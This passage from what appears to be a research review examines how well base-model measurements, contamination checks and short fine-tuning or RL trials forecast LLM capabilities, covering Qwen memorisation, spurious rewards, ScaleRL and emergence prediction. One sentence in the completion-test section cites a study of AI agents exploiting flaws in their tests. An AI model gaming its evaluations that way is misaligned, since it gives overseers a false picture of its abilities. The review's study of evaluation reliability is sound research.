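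The isolated-step measurement is even harder on natural tasks, because someone has to decide what the steps are. Qu suggests taking them from solutions by people, stronger models or programs, and checking several ways of dividing each solution. The minimum depends on this choice, since a finer division adds tests, any of which could fail because of a badly worded prompt. Another proposal, which may be easier to use, is to give the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes. If success rises sharply, the model can probably do the later steps but has trouble reaching them. This method requires a correct solution but no list of skills. The published results don't include it, so its predictive value is unknown.

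Testing every step a problem requires could still miss which reasoning methods a model has learned. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained three versions of their model that all scored about 80 percent on short problems. One reasoned forward from the start of the problem, one worked backward from the end, and one had learned both methods and chose between them at random. On longer problems, the forward version scored 57 percent before RL and 58 percent after. The mixed version went from 47 percent to 96 percent because it learned which method suited which problem. Testing single arithmetic steps wouldn't have revealed the mixed version's advantage. Sampling several answers per problem probably would have, since a model that picks a method at random soon tries the better one.

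The training results carry over to more natural problems better than the step measurements do. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Adding pairs of joined problems to the RL data raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent for a four-billion-parameter model, and from 58 to 78 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. These models could already solve many of the chains, so the experiment doesn't test the case with no observed successes. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL on two separate mathematical skills usually failed to carry over to problems that required both, much like Yuan's RL on single functions.

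A developer who wants to know what RL could do with a model should therefore include combined problems in the trial, starting with ones the model occasionally solves. If it solves none, a small set of worked examples may help it start solving some. In Qu's experiment, 300 examples were enough for every version to solve some problems, and anyone who downloads a model's weights could write that many.

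## Undisclosed training data and contamination

Researchers who build synthetic tasks choose their models' training data, but for most public base models, only the developer knows what the training data contained, and even the developer may not have searched all of it. The data may include questions or answers from the tests that forecasters use, which is called contamination, or many legitimate examples of the kind of task being tested. Either can mislead a forecaster who has only the finished weights.

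### Which way the error goes

Contamination usually makes a base model look more capable than it will be on new problems.

| Predictor | Effect of leaked material | Likely error in a forecast for new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Recalled answers count as solved problems | Too high |
| Pass@k | Recalled answers count as successful attempts | Too high |
| Loss on domain text | Memorised passages have almost no loss | Too high |
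| Counts of reasoning behaviours | Copied solutions contain checks that the model may not make elsewhere | Too high |
| Gain in a trial RL run | Training brings out stored answers, or adds little because the model already recalls them | Too high or too low |

Contamination inflates pass@k by an amount that depends on k. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 percent of the problems and has a 1 percent chance of solving each of the rest. Its pass@1 is about 21 percent and its pass@100 is about 71 percent. Without the leak, the figures would be 1 and 63 percent. If the model instead recalls a leaked answer only once in a hundred attempts, the leak mainly raises pass@k at large k, where the recalled answer looks like a rare solution that RLVR could reinforce.

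Loss is sensitive to even a small leak. If a model has memorised a tenth of a text and predicts the rest at 0.50 bits per character, its average falls to 0.45. That drop of 0.05 is more than twice the 0.02 difference between the two models in the earlier tokenizer example.

Contamination can also make forecasts too low, because the regression is fitted to older models whose scores may be contaminated. Suppose RL always adds 30 points to a model's true score. Leaked questions have added 10 points to the base scores of all the older models, but their final scores come from a fresh test. The fitted line will then add only 20 points to a measured base score, so a clean new model that scores 40 gets a forecast of 60 but reaches 70. If only the new model is contaminated, the forecast is too high. A model with a true score of 40 and a measured score of 50 gets a forecast of 80 but still reaches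 70. If the final scores also come from the leaked test, the forecast may look accurate but be wrong about performance on new problems.

### Completing a question from its first half

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for contamination by giving models only the first part of a test question. In one example, the prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which is about how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

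The table shows how often each model, given the first 60 percent of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. AMC is a set of American school competition problems, and LiveMathBench is the May 2025 version of a regularly updated test.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
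| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2 percent correctly and Llama 1 percent. This difference is hard to explain unless the Qwen models were trained on many of the older questions, probably with solutions. Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3.

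But a test's age alone doesn't determine whether a model has memorised it. Minerva dates from 2022, and the Qwen models completed only one of its 272 problems. This difference between tests matters for Yue's claim that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when given enough attempts. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in that study, and recall may account for some of them, since the model could complete four of the 30 questions word for word. Recall is a less likely explanation for the same pattern on Minerva, although Yue's largest gap there was for a 32-billion-parameter model that Wu did not test.

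The test also has false positives, because the end of a question can be easy to guess. Given the first 80 percent of each question, Llama completed 17.8 percent of the questions in MATH-500 and 10 percent of those in AIME 2025, which was too new for it to have memorised. A completion rate is therefore most useful when compared with the same model's rate on new questions.

### Random rewards on generated arithmetic

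RL with random rewards improves Qwen models on MATH-500, a result the next part covers in detail. Wu's team suspected that it did so by bringing out memorised answers. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems no model could have seen before. Each problem is an expression with 1 to 20 steps, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes.

The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be paid. For an output a and a correct answer b, the reward was instead

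r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An output of 101 when the answer is 100 loses 0.5 for the absolute error and 0.005 for the relative error, so it earns 0.495.

The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced small, unstable improvements on five-step problems and less improvement on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never beat its own best of 16, even with correct rewards, so the Qwen model seems to be both contaminated and better at mathematics.

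This does not rule out mathematical ability as the cause of the gains on MATH-500, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it does. Long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more ways than being new, and a model could improve under random rewards on other new problems that suit it better, as OLMo did in a later experiment.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in separate 300-step GRPO runs, each with a different reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

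| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 points |

Other results cast doubt on the idea that the training behind the 24-point gain taught the model mathematics. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse. Qwen's gains also shrank on new questions. On AIME 2024, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct answers. On AIME 2025, which is newer than any of the models, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage.

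Much of the gain may come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt rather than from learning. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team describes a prompt unrelated to the task that raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, only two points less than training with coin tosses did. Wu and colleagues likewise found that most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL brought it up to the score it already had without Qwen's chat template. Liu's experiments with templates also showed that an unsuitable prompt makes the gain from RL look larger than it is.

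Shao attributes the gain to RL strengthening a habit from pretraining. Before RL, 65 percent of the model's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent for those without. With random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually rose to 95.6 percent. Averaged over the different rewards, 58 percent of the gain came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code.

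Making the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points, because neither was good at reasoning in code. But code is only part of the explanation. When training rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model gained just as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests.

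### Why a coin toss can teach anything

Random rewards should, on average, push a model in no particular direction, because in GRPO a random reward is as likely to raise the probability of an answer as to lower it. But GRPO also has a clipping rule, which discourages changing a token's probability too much in a single round of updates. The limits are usually 20 percent above and below the old value. Under random rewards, the rule tends to push a probability back up when it has fallen below the lower limit and back down when it has risen above the upper one.

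In Wu's example, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push the token's probability up. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and clipping pushes it both ways. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already does with high probability. When Shao's team removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

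Wu and Shao largely agree on this mechanism but disagree about what it strengthens. Wu's team thinks it mostly strengthens memorised answers, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorisation. The abstract of Shao and colleagues' February 2026 revision gives clipping as the main explanation and code as one example of the habits clipping can amplify. It adds that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any "genuine capability improvements".

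*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping. It proposes instead that a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so training with such rewards harms it less. The paper argues that its training data was uncontaminated because none of its datasets are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, since a list of sources doesn't show what a large web crawl picked up.

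### OLMo checkpoints in 2026

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2. It used newly generated problems in the style of GSM8K, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5 percent of the problems. Random rewards raised this by an average of 4.3 points and correct rewards by 79.5. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, it solved 13.5 percent, and random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points. So leaked answers can't be the only reason that random rewards work. But the effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point gain, and only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average, while one lost 11.8.

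To test the explanation based on accuracy, Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the early mid-training one on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so that both had the same number of wrong answers reinforced. With answers from the pretraining checkpoint, the pretraining checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points and the mid-training one gained 4.5. With answers from the mid-training checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Something about the model other than the quality of its answers must affect how it responds to the training.

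In another test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, the score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When the whole prompt was random, no run scored above 23 percent at any point. The model almost certainly did not learn mathematics from random tokens. It may have learned to answer in a way that made better use of what it already knew, and the team accepts that the cause could be that superficial.

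The OLMo mid-training data included material chosen for particular tasks, so testing on newly generated problems rules out memorised answers but not practice on similar problems. Such practice is probably a large part of the explanation.

The most useful result for forecasting may come from two checkpoints that both scored 3.5 percent before RL. With correct rewards, one reached 8.5 percent in its best run and the other reached 55 percent. No forecast based on the initial score alone could have distinguished them. The gain from random rewards is also an unreliable predictor, since it was small for the end-of-pretraining checkpoint that finished at 61.5 to 90.5 percent with correct rewards.

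### Practice at the format of a test

Practice at a test's format can raise a model's score even without leaked questions, as DeepSeek's experiment with multiple-choice questions showed. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats such practice as legitimate and more or less unavoidable. Some developers put instruction data into pretraining, and others choose their data mixture by its effect on benchmarks.

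They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, dividing them by whether training took place before or after November 2023. Around then, developers began to describe such practices in their reports. The regression was

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the level of log-compute at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

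The team then fine-tuned every model for three passes on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, some of them starting from chance level, and the newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant. The rankings also changed, with models moving an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and one moving 21.

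The team changed the format of the tests to check whether leaked answers had caused the original gap. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer text it assigns the highest probability, and in this format the newer models had no advantage. When the team listed the options as A to D and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, a gap about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. The gap on MMLU disappeared when they scored the answer texts instead. Memorised answers should have helped at least somewhat in both formats, so the newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more.

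This makes equal fine-tuning a good way to correct for unequal practice, and the later train-before-test study applied it to many more benchmarks. It doesn't remove memorised answers, because a model that could reproduce them before fine-tuning probably still can afterwards. No clear gap remained, which suggests that leaks gave the newer models little advantage on average, but an individual model could still have been badly contaminated.

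The remedy also makes results easier to predict. After the older models trained on 64,000 multiple-choice examples, a linear fit on log compute explained 95 percent of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 63 percent. The compute at which scores rose above chance fell from about 10²² to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A forecast based only on the smaller models' base scores would have been too low.

Ruan and colleagues argued that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that these differences may come mainly from practice on test tasks. If so, a family's apparent efficiency does little to predict what its models could do after someone else fine-tunes them on plenty of task data. For a dangerous skill, though, such data may be hard to get. This is also the main practical limit of the remedy, which is to fine-tune every model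 on the same task data before comparing them.

### Making Llama respond like Qwen

The large effect of hidden data raises the question of how Qwen acquired the habits that helped it so much on Countdown. Outsiders can't answer this without the training data, but they can try to give another model the same habits. *OctoThinker* tried this with Llama-3.2-3B, in an experiment far larger than Gandhi's.

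When trained with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems, the original Llama began many answers by boxing a result and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It gained little on most tests and got worse on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-3B improved substantially with the same training, and its answers grew longer at a sensible rate.

The team then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens from different collections of mathematical web text before applying the same RL. MegaMath-Web-Pro made the RL much more effective. A version of FineMath helped only marginally, and the model still repeated itself up to the length limit. FineMath did better in Liu's experiments, where the same Llama model's score after RL more than doubled. Adding long worked reasoning to the mixture increased the gains from RL but made training unstable. The researchers fixed this by changing the prompt and raising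 the length limit in stages.

The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion tokens with short reasoning, long reasoning or both, which produced three variants of the model. After RL, the long-reasoning variant of the three-billion-parameter Llama model did about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. This shows that Llama's architecture and size didn't prevent it from catching up, though it doesn't prove that Qwen had the same kind of training.

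Base scores predicted these results poorly. In a separate run, checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens had similar base scores, but the later one did better after RL. The ranking of the final variants also changed after RL. The table shows the average score before RL on four mathematics tests.

| Three-billion-parameter model | Average before RL | Result after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | Well behind Qwen2.5-3B |
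| Long reasoning | 23.5% | About level with Qwen2.5-3B |
| Short reasoning | 25.5% | Slightly behind the long variant |
| Both | 27.3% | Slightly behind the long variant |

Of the three variants, the one with the lowest base score scored highest after RL, so a forecast based on base scores would have picked the wrong one. The differences after RL were small, and at one billion parameters the long variant did slightly worse than the others.

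Some of the improvement probably comes from training on questions like those in the tests. Two of the question sets in the final recipe derive from benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH. The team chose these sets because they resemble competition problems, after finding that questions from ordinary web pages helped less. All the evaluations were in mathematics, so they don't show how far the benefit extends to other reasoning.

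Equal fine-tuning removed the difference between Dominguez-Olmedo's older and newer models, whereas *OctoThinker* found that earlier training made a large difference to RL. These results are compatible because the fine-tuning used 600,000 worked problems, enough to make up for any such training the models had missed, while the RL in *OctoThinker* supplied no solutions. Hidden mid-training should therefore matter more for forecasts about people who have no solutions to train on than for forecasts about those who can collect or generate them.

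### Checks for outsiders and developers

People outside the developer can check for contamination most simply by testing a model on questions written after its release. The answers can't have been in the training data, but there are never many such questions. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of about nine percentage points if it attempts each problem once. New questions may also be harder than old ones, so it helps to test several model families and see whose accuracy drops the most between old and new questions.

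Changing the old questions, known as a perturbation test, gives a larger test. If a model has memorised only the final answers, new numbers should make it fail. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when the numbers changed, even though Wu's test suggests that it had memorised many of the questions. The model evidently had a method that worked for similar problems. But in the examples they print, it stopped using code when the same problem had a different story. A perturbation test therefore shows only whether performance depends on the changed feature, and passing it doesn't prove that the training data didn't contain the test questions.

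Completion tests need only the model and the benchmark, and they can produce striking evidence, as Wu's results show. They can miss a model that learned from reworded questions, because it may know the solution without being able to reproduce the original text. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit flaws in their tests, notes that a search for matching strings can also miss paraphrased text, and that datasets derived from a benchmark can leak it without an exact match.

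A developer can search the training data directly for benchmark items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly careful search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. That is about five million possible pairs, which is manageable, but searching trillions of tokens of pretraining text the same way would be far harder. The search also left out the reference answers, so it would miss a document containing only answers. Finding no matches in the fine-tuning data also doesn't show whether the test items were in the base model's pretraining data.

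Outsiders can check for contamination themselves when a model's training data is fully public. OLMo's training data and checkpoints are public, so a researcher can look up whether a test question was in the data and when the model saw it. Researchers could also use OLMo to measure how reliable other checks are, for example by running Wu's completion test on questions known to be in its data and counting how many the test misses. That miss rate would help them interpret results of zero for closed models, though it might differ for a model of another size or one that saw each question more often.

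Before a release, a developer could combine these checks with equal fine-tuning for every model, and test the models on private questions that it has never published or trained on. If the new model does much better than older ones on public tests but not on the private questions, its public scores are probably inflated. If its advantage disappears after equal fine-tuning, the developer shouldn't use its higher base scores to predict that it will end up more capable. The developer could still underestimate a model, because mid-training can have benefits that appear only after RL.

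## Short trial runs and extrapolated training curves

Some of a base model's potential shows only after fine-tuning, so a forecaster may do better to fine-tune it briefly and extrapolate. In the earlier notation, the forecaster observes Y(θ, m, b) at a few small budgets b and predicts Y(θ, m, B) at the full budget B. A trial run takes more compute than measuring the base model alone, but it also shows how the model responds to training.

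### Fine-tuning on a little data

In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) used small trials to choose among 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were translating English to Chinese (WMT19), summarising paragraphs (Gigaword) and following mixed instructions (FLAN). They fine-tuned each model on 200 examples, then 400, and so on up to about 1.6 million, and measured the loss on held-out examples.

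On logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first, then faster, and finally along a nearly straight line. They call the slow start the pre-power phase and the straight part the power phase. Earlier scaling laws for fine-tuning can't produce a slow start, because on these axes their curves only flatten as data grows. The rectified scaling law can:

L(D) = a / (D_l + D^β) + E.

Here D is the number of examples, E is the loss the model would approach with unlimited data, and a and β are constants. The new term, D_l, represents what the model has already learned about the task from pretraining. While D^β is small compared with D_l, extra examples make little difference. Both laws have four constants for each model and task, but the new law's average fitting error was 0.007, compared with 0.036 for the older one.

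Suppose D_l is 1,000 and β is 0.5. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 removes only 8 percent of the loss above E. The next hundredfold increase removes 45 percent of what is left, and the one after that removes 82 percent of the remainder. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two points would badly underestimate how much the model improves with more data.

The selection method tries to avoid this by using only points from the power phase. It fine-tunes the model on the largest sample the budget allows, then on half of it, then a quarter, and so on, fitting a straight line to the results. Once it has at least three points, it stops when a new point is too far from the line, which suggests that the sample is small enough to be in the slow phase. It then extends the line to the full dataset.

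The table shows how closely each predictor correlated with performance after full fine-tuning.

| Predictor | Share of data used | FLAN | WMT19 | Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | None | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Performance before fine-tuning | None | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| Performance after a trial | 1/512 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Extrapolated from trials | 1/512 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
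| Performance after a trial | 1/8 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Extrapolated from trials | 1/8 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Extrapolation helps because the model that does best on a small sample may not do best on a large one. In one comparison, a 256-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT model led on small samples, but the 124-million-parameter LaMini-GPT overtook it as the samples grew.

These correlations are for loss, and the translation experiments by Isik and colleagues showed that loss after fine-tuning can keep improving when skill doesn't. Lin and colleagues also average the loss over tokens, but their models use different tokenizers, which may account for part of the ranking. They acknowledge that the method works less well when every trial falls in the pre-power phase. This is most likely for hard tasks and weak models, when a developer might be most tempted to conclude that a model has no potential.

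### Predicting a run from its first 100 steps

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a single planned fine-tuning run, given its dataset, learning rate and batch size. Of the 24 features it uses, fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and the model's perplexity on it. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 training steps, and include how steadily the loss falls and how far the weights move. A program that combines many small decision trees, trained on finished runs, predicts the score from these features.

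To train and test the predictor, they made over 1,300 variants of public instruction datasets by taking samples, selecting subjects and adding wrong labels. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the variants with LoRA and tested it on MMLU. These are the predictor's errors on 370 runs held out from its training.

| Basis of the forecast | Typical error, in points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
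| Trial run's loss, extended in a straight line | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Model's perplexity on the dataset | 6.58 | 32.8% |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial-run features only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| Speed at which the trial run's loss falls | 3.33 | 67.5% |
| Scores of small stand-in models | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| All 24 features | 1.47 | 95.1% |

The error more than halved when the predictor had both kinds of features, so the two kinds evidently carry different information. Doubling the trial from 100 to 200 steps barely improved the result.

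The test was probably easier than it looks. The researchers split the runs at random, so variants of the same original dataset could appear in both the predictor's training runs and the held-out runs. The scores also ranged widely. One run they examine closely ended at 20.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and only 2.9 percent of the held-out runs scored above 70 percent. Much of what the predictor learned may therefore be how badly a run damages the model.

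The forecasts were also less reliable for the best runs. When Luo and colleagues used the forecasts to pick runs likely to score above 50 percent, they identified 96 percent of the runs that did. At a threshold of 70 percent, they identified 84 percent. The second figure is based on only about 11 runs, but those runs matter most for estimating a maximum.

The biggest limitation for forecasting a new release is that all the runs start from the same model, which had already been instruction-tuned. The predictor's training runs cover many datasets and settings but only one θ, so it can't have learned how differences between base models affect the outcome. The researchers collected 400 more runs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 450 for Qwen2-0.5B, and trained a new predictor for each model. The typical errors were 5.02 and 3.75 points, respectively. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show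 that a predictor trained on one model would work for another.

### How much a longer trial can help

Three of the same researchers examine the limits of such forecasts in theory. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, let R be the final score, I_c everything known after c steps of a run, and I_∞ the complete record of its training. The expected squared error of the best possible forecast is then

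E[Var(R | I_c)] = E[Var(R | I_∞)] + E[Var(R | I_c) − Var(R | I_∞)].

The first term stays the same however long the forecaster watches. The second, which they call optimisation variance, shrinks as more of the run becomes visible. Their main result limits how quickly it can shrink:

optimisation variance ≥ K · c^(−α), approximately, for large c,

where K and α are positive constants that depend on the task and the training method. If the variance follows this limit, halving it takes twice as many steps when α is 1 and four times as many when α is 0.5.

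The proof assumes that training has settled into a region where the updates behave regularly and small changes to the weights cause proportionately small changes in the score. It relies on standard results about noisy optimisation, and its main example is a learning rate that falls as a power of the step number. Luo and colleagues stress that the limit may not describe the early part of a run, when loss can change abruptly. Short trials take place in that early part, so the theorem has little direct bearing on a 100-step trial.

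A second theorem gives the best length for a trial, assuming that the variance equals K · c^(−α) and that each step costs λ:

c* = (αK / (γλ))^(1/(α+1)),

where γ converts cost into the units of squared error. At this length, one more step would reduce the expected error by exactly as much as it costs.

The experiments ran each task 1,500 times at each trial length, using different random seeds, and measured how much the results varied. The variation fell quickly for SST-2 (labelling film reviews as positive or negative) and slowly for GSM8K (maths word problems). A trial long enough for a simple classification task may therefore be much too short for a reasoning task. This evidence is useful but indirect because, as the paper acknowledges, variation between runs is a substitute for forecast error.

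The paper attributes the constant term partly to a poor match between model and data, but this interpretation is doubtful. The complete record of a run includes the final weights, which determine the score apart from noise in the test. A poor match can lower the score without making it uncertain, so the size of the constant term doesn't show how capable the model could become.

### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

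Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether the early part of an RL run predicts the rest. They fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b),

where R is the average pass rate on held-out problems and C is the RL compute so far. R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the plateau, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Most experiments used a model with eight billion parameters that had already been through SFT on worked reasoning.

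A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run and extended to 100,000 forecast a plateau of 0.645. A later fit to the complete run gave 0.655. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a shorter run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the plateau.

Accuracy depends on choosing the right kind of curve. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a plateau of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the prediction to 0.74. The S-shaped curve was much more stable, but its fitting procedure only searched plateaus between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have predicted a higher one.

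*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with one that has no plateau, in which the pass rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed part of the runs with an average R-squared above 0.99. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the observed compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. A plateau usually appears only late in training, so both curves may fit a short trial equally well, leaving no way to tell whether there is a ceiling or where it is.

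Extrapolation also works only if training stays stable. When Khatri's team ran a DeepSeek-style GRPO recipe, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more answers hit the token limit. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier points would not have predicted this.

### Choices that move the plateau

Some training choices changed the height of the curve's plateau, while others mainly changed how fast the curve reached it. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the plateau from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing the loss function also raised it substantially. Changing how the advantages were scaled made little difference to the plateau.

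The next table shows fitted values for the team's finished recipe, which they call ScaleRL.

| Version of ScaleRL | GPU-hours to half the gain | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, eight-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Batches of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 0.710 |

A version that improves more slowly can therefore end up with a higher pass rate. If the standard and long-answer versions both started at a pass rate of 0.40, then on their fitted curves the standard version would lead by 0.59 to 0.48 after 8,000 GPU-hours but trail by 0.61 to 0.63 after 50,000. Someone who compared only the early scores, without extrapolating, would choose the wrong version for the longer run.

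Whether a choice moves the plateau also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid the choices in ScaleRL one at a time, including the precise arithmetic and the new loss function, the plateau stayed within the 0.02 margin each time. The paper is also not fully consistent about which choices move the plateau. It lists the selection of training problems among those that mainly affect speed, but in one of its experiments, dropping problems the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time raised the plateau.

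The plateau is measured on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. An accurate forecast of the held-out pass rate may therefore not predict benchmark scores well.

### Predicting when a skill will appear

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned weak models to predict when stronger ones would acquire a skill without fine-tuning. They describe a model's score by

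score = s · max(E − L, 0) + g,

where L is its pretraining loss, g is roughly the score from guessing, and s is the rate of improvement once the loss drops below the threshold E. Fine-tuning moves the threshold to a higher loss, so weaker models can do the task, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. With D examples, the threshold is

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c,

where k, α and c are fitted constants. Reducing D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt gives the predicted threshold for a model that nobody has fine-tuned.

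They fitted this law to checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, nearly all of which scored no better than chance with a few examples in the prompt. On four benchmarks, the predictions were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) of the actual thresholds, which they worked out using models with seven and 13 billion parameters. When they left out the later checkpoints, the method could predict ahead by a factor of 4.3 in pretraining compute on MMLU and 3.9 on GSM8K, but only about 2 on the other two benchmarks.

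An error of 0.1 nats may not be small for large models. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent. Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill would appear once loss fell by another 0.15 nats, which they estimate would take a model with about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this because no such Llama 2 model exists. By that estimate, 0.15 nats corresponds to more than a fourfold increase in size, so a prediction could count as successful by their standard and still be far off in size.

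*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, a 2025 extension to SWE-bench, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The success rate rose from 5 percent without fine-tuning to as much as 44 percent with it. The law was fitted to each model separately, with a typical error of 2.22 for Llama and 1.02 for Qwen. These fits are weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a larger model would be.

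Both studies use fine-tuned models to forecast models that have not been fine-tuned, whereas a developer preparing a release needs to do the reverse. The jump from 5 to 44 percent is more directly useful to a developer because it shows that a low score before fine-tuning may be a poor predictor of the score afterwards.

### What the extra compute buys

Each of Lin's trials uses half as much data as the one before, so together they use less than twice the compute of the first. Starting with 1/512 of the data therefore takes at most 1/256 of the compute for full fine-tuning. These trials predicted the outcome far better than the untouched model's performance did. In the train-before-test study, perplexity before fine-tuning was a much better guide to base models than untouched performance was in Lin's study. One likely reason is that Lin's set mixed base, instruction-tuned and multilingual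 models with different architectures. A trial is probably most worthwhile when the candidates differ in these ways, or when one has had unusual mid-training.

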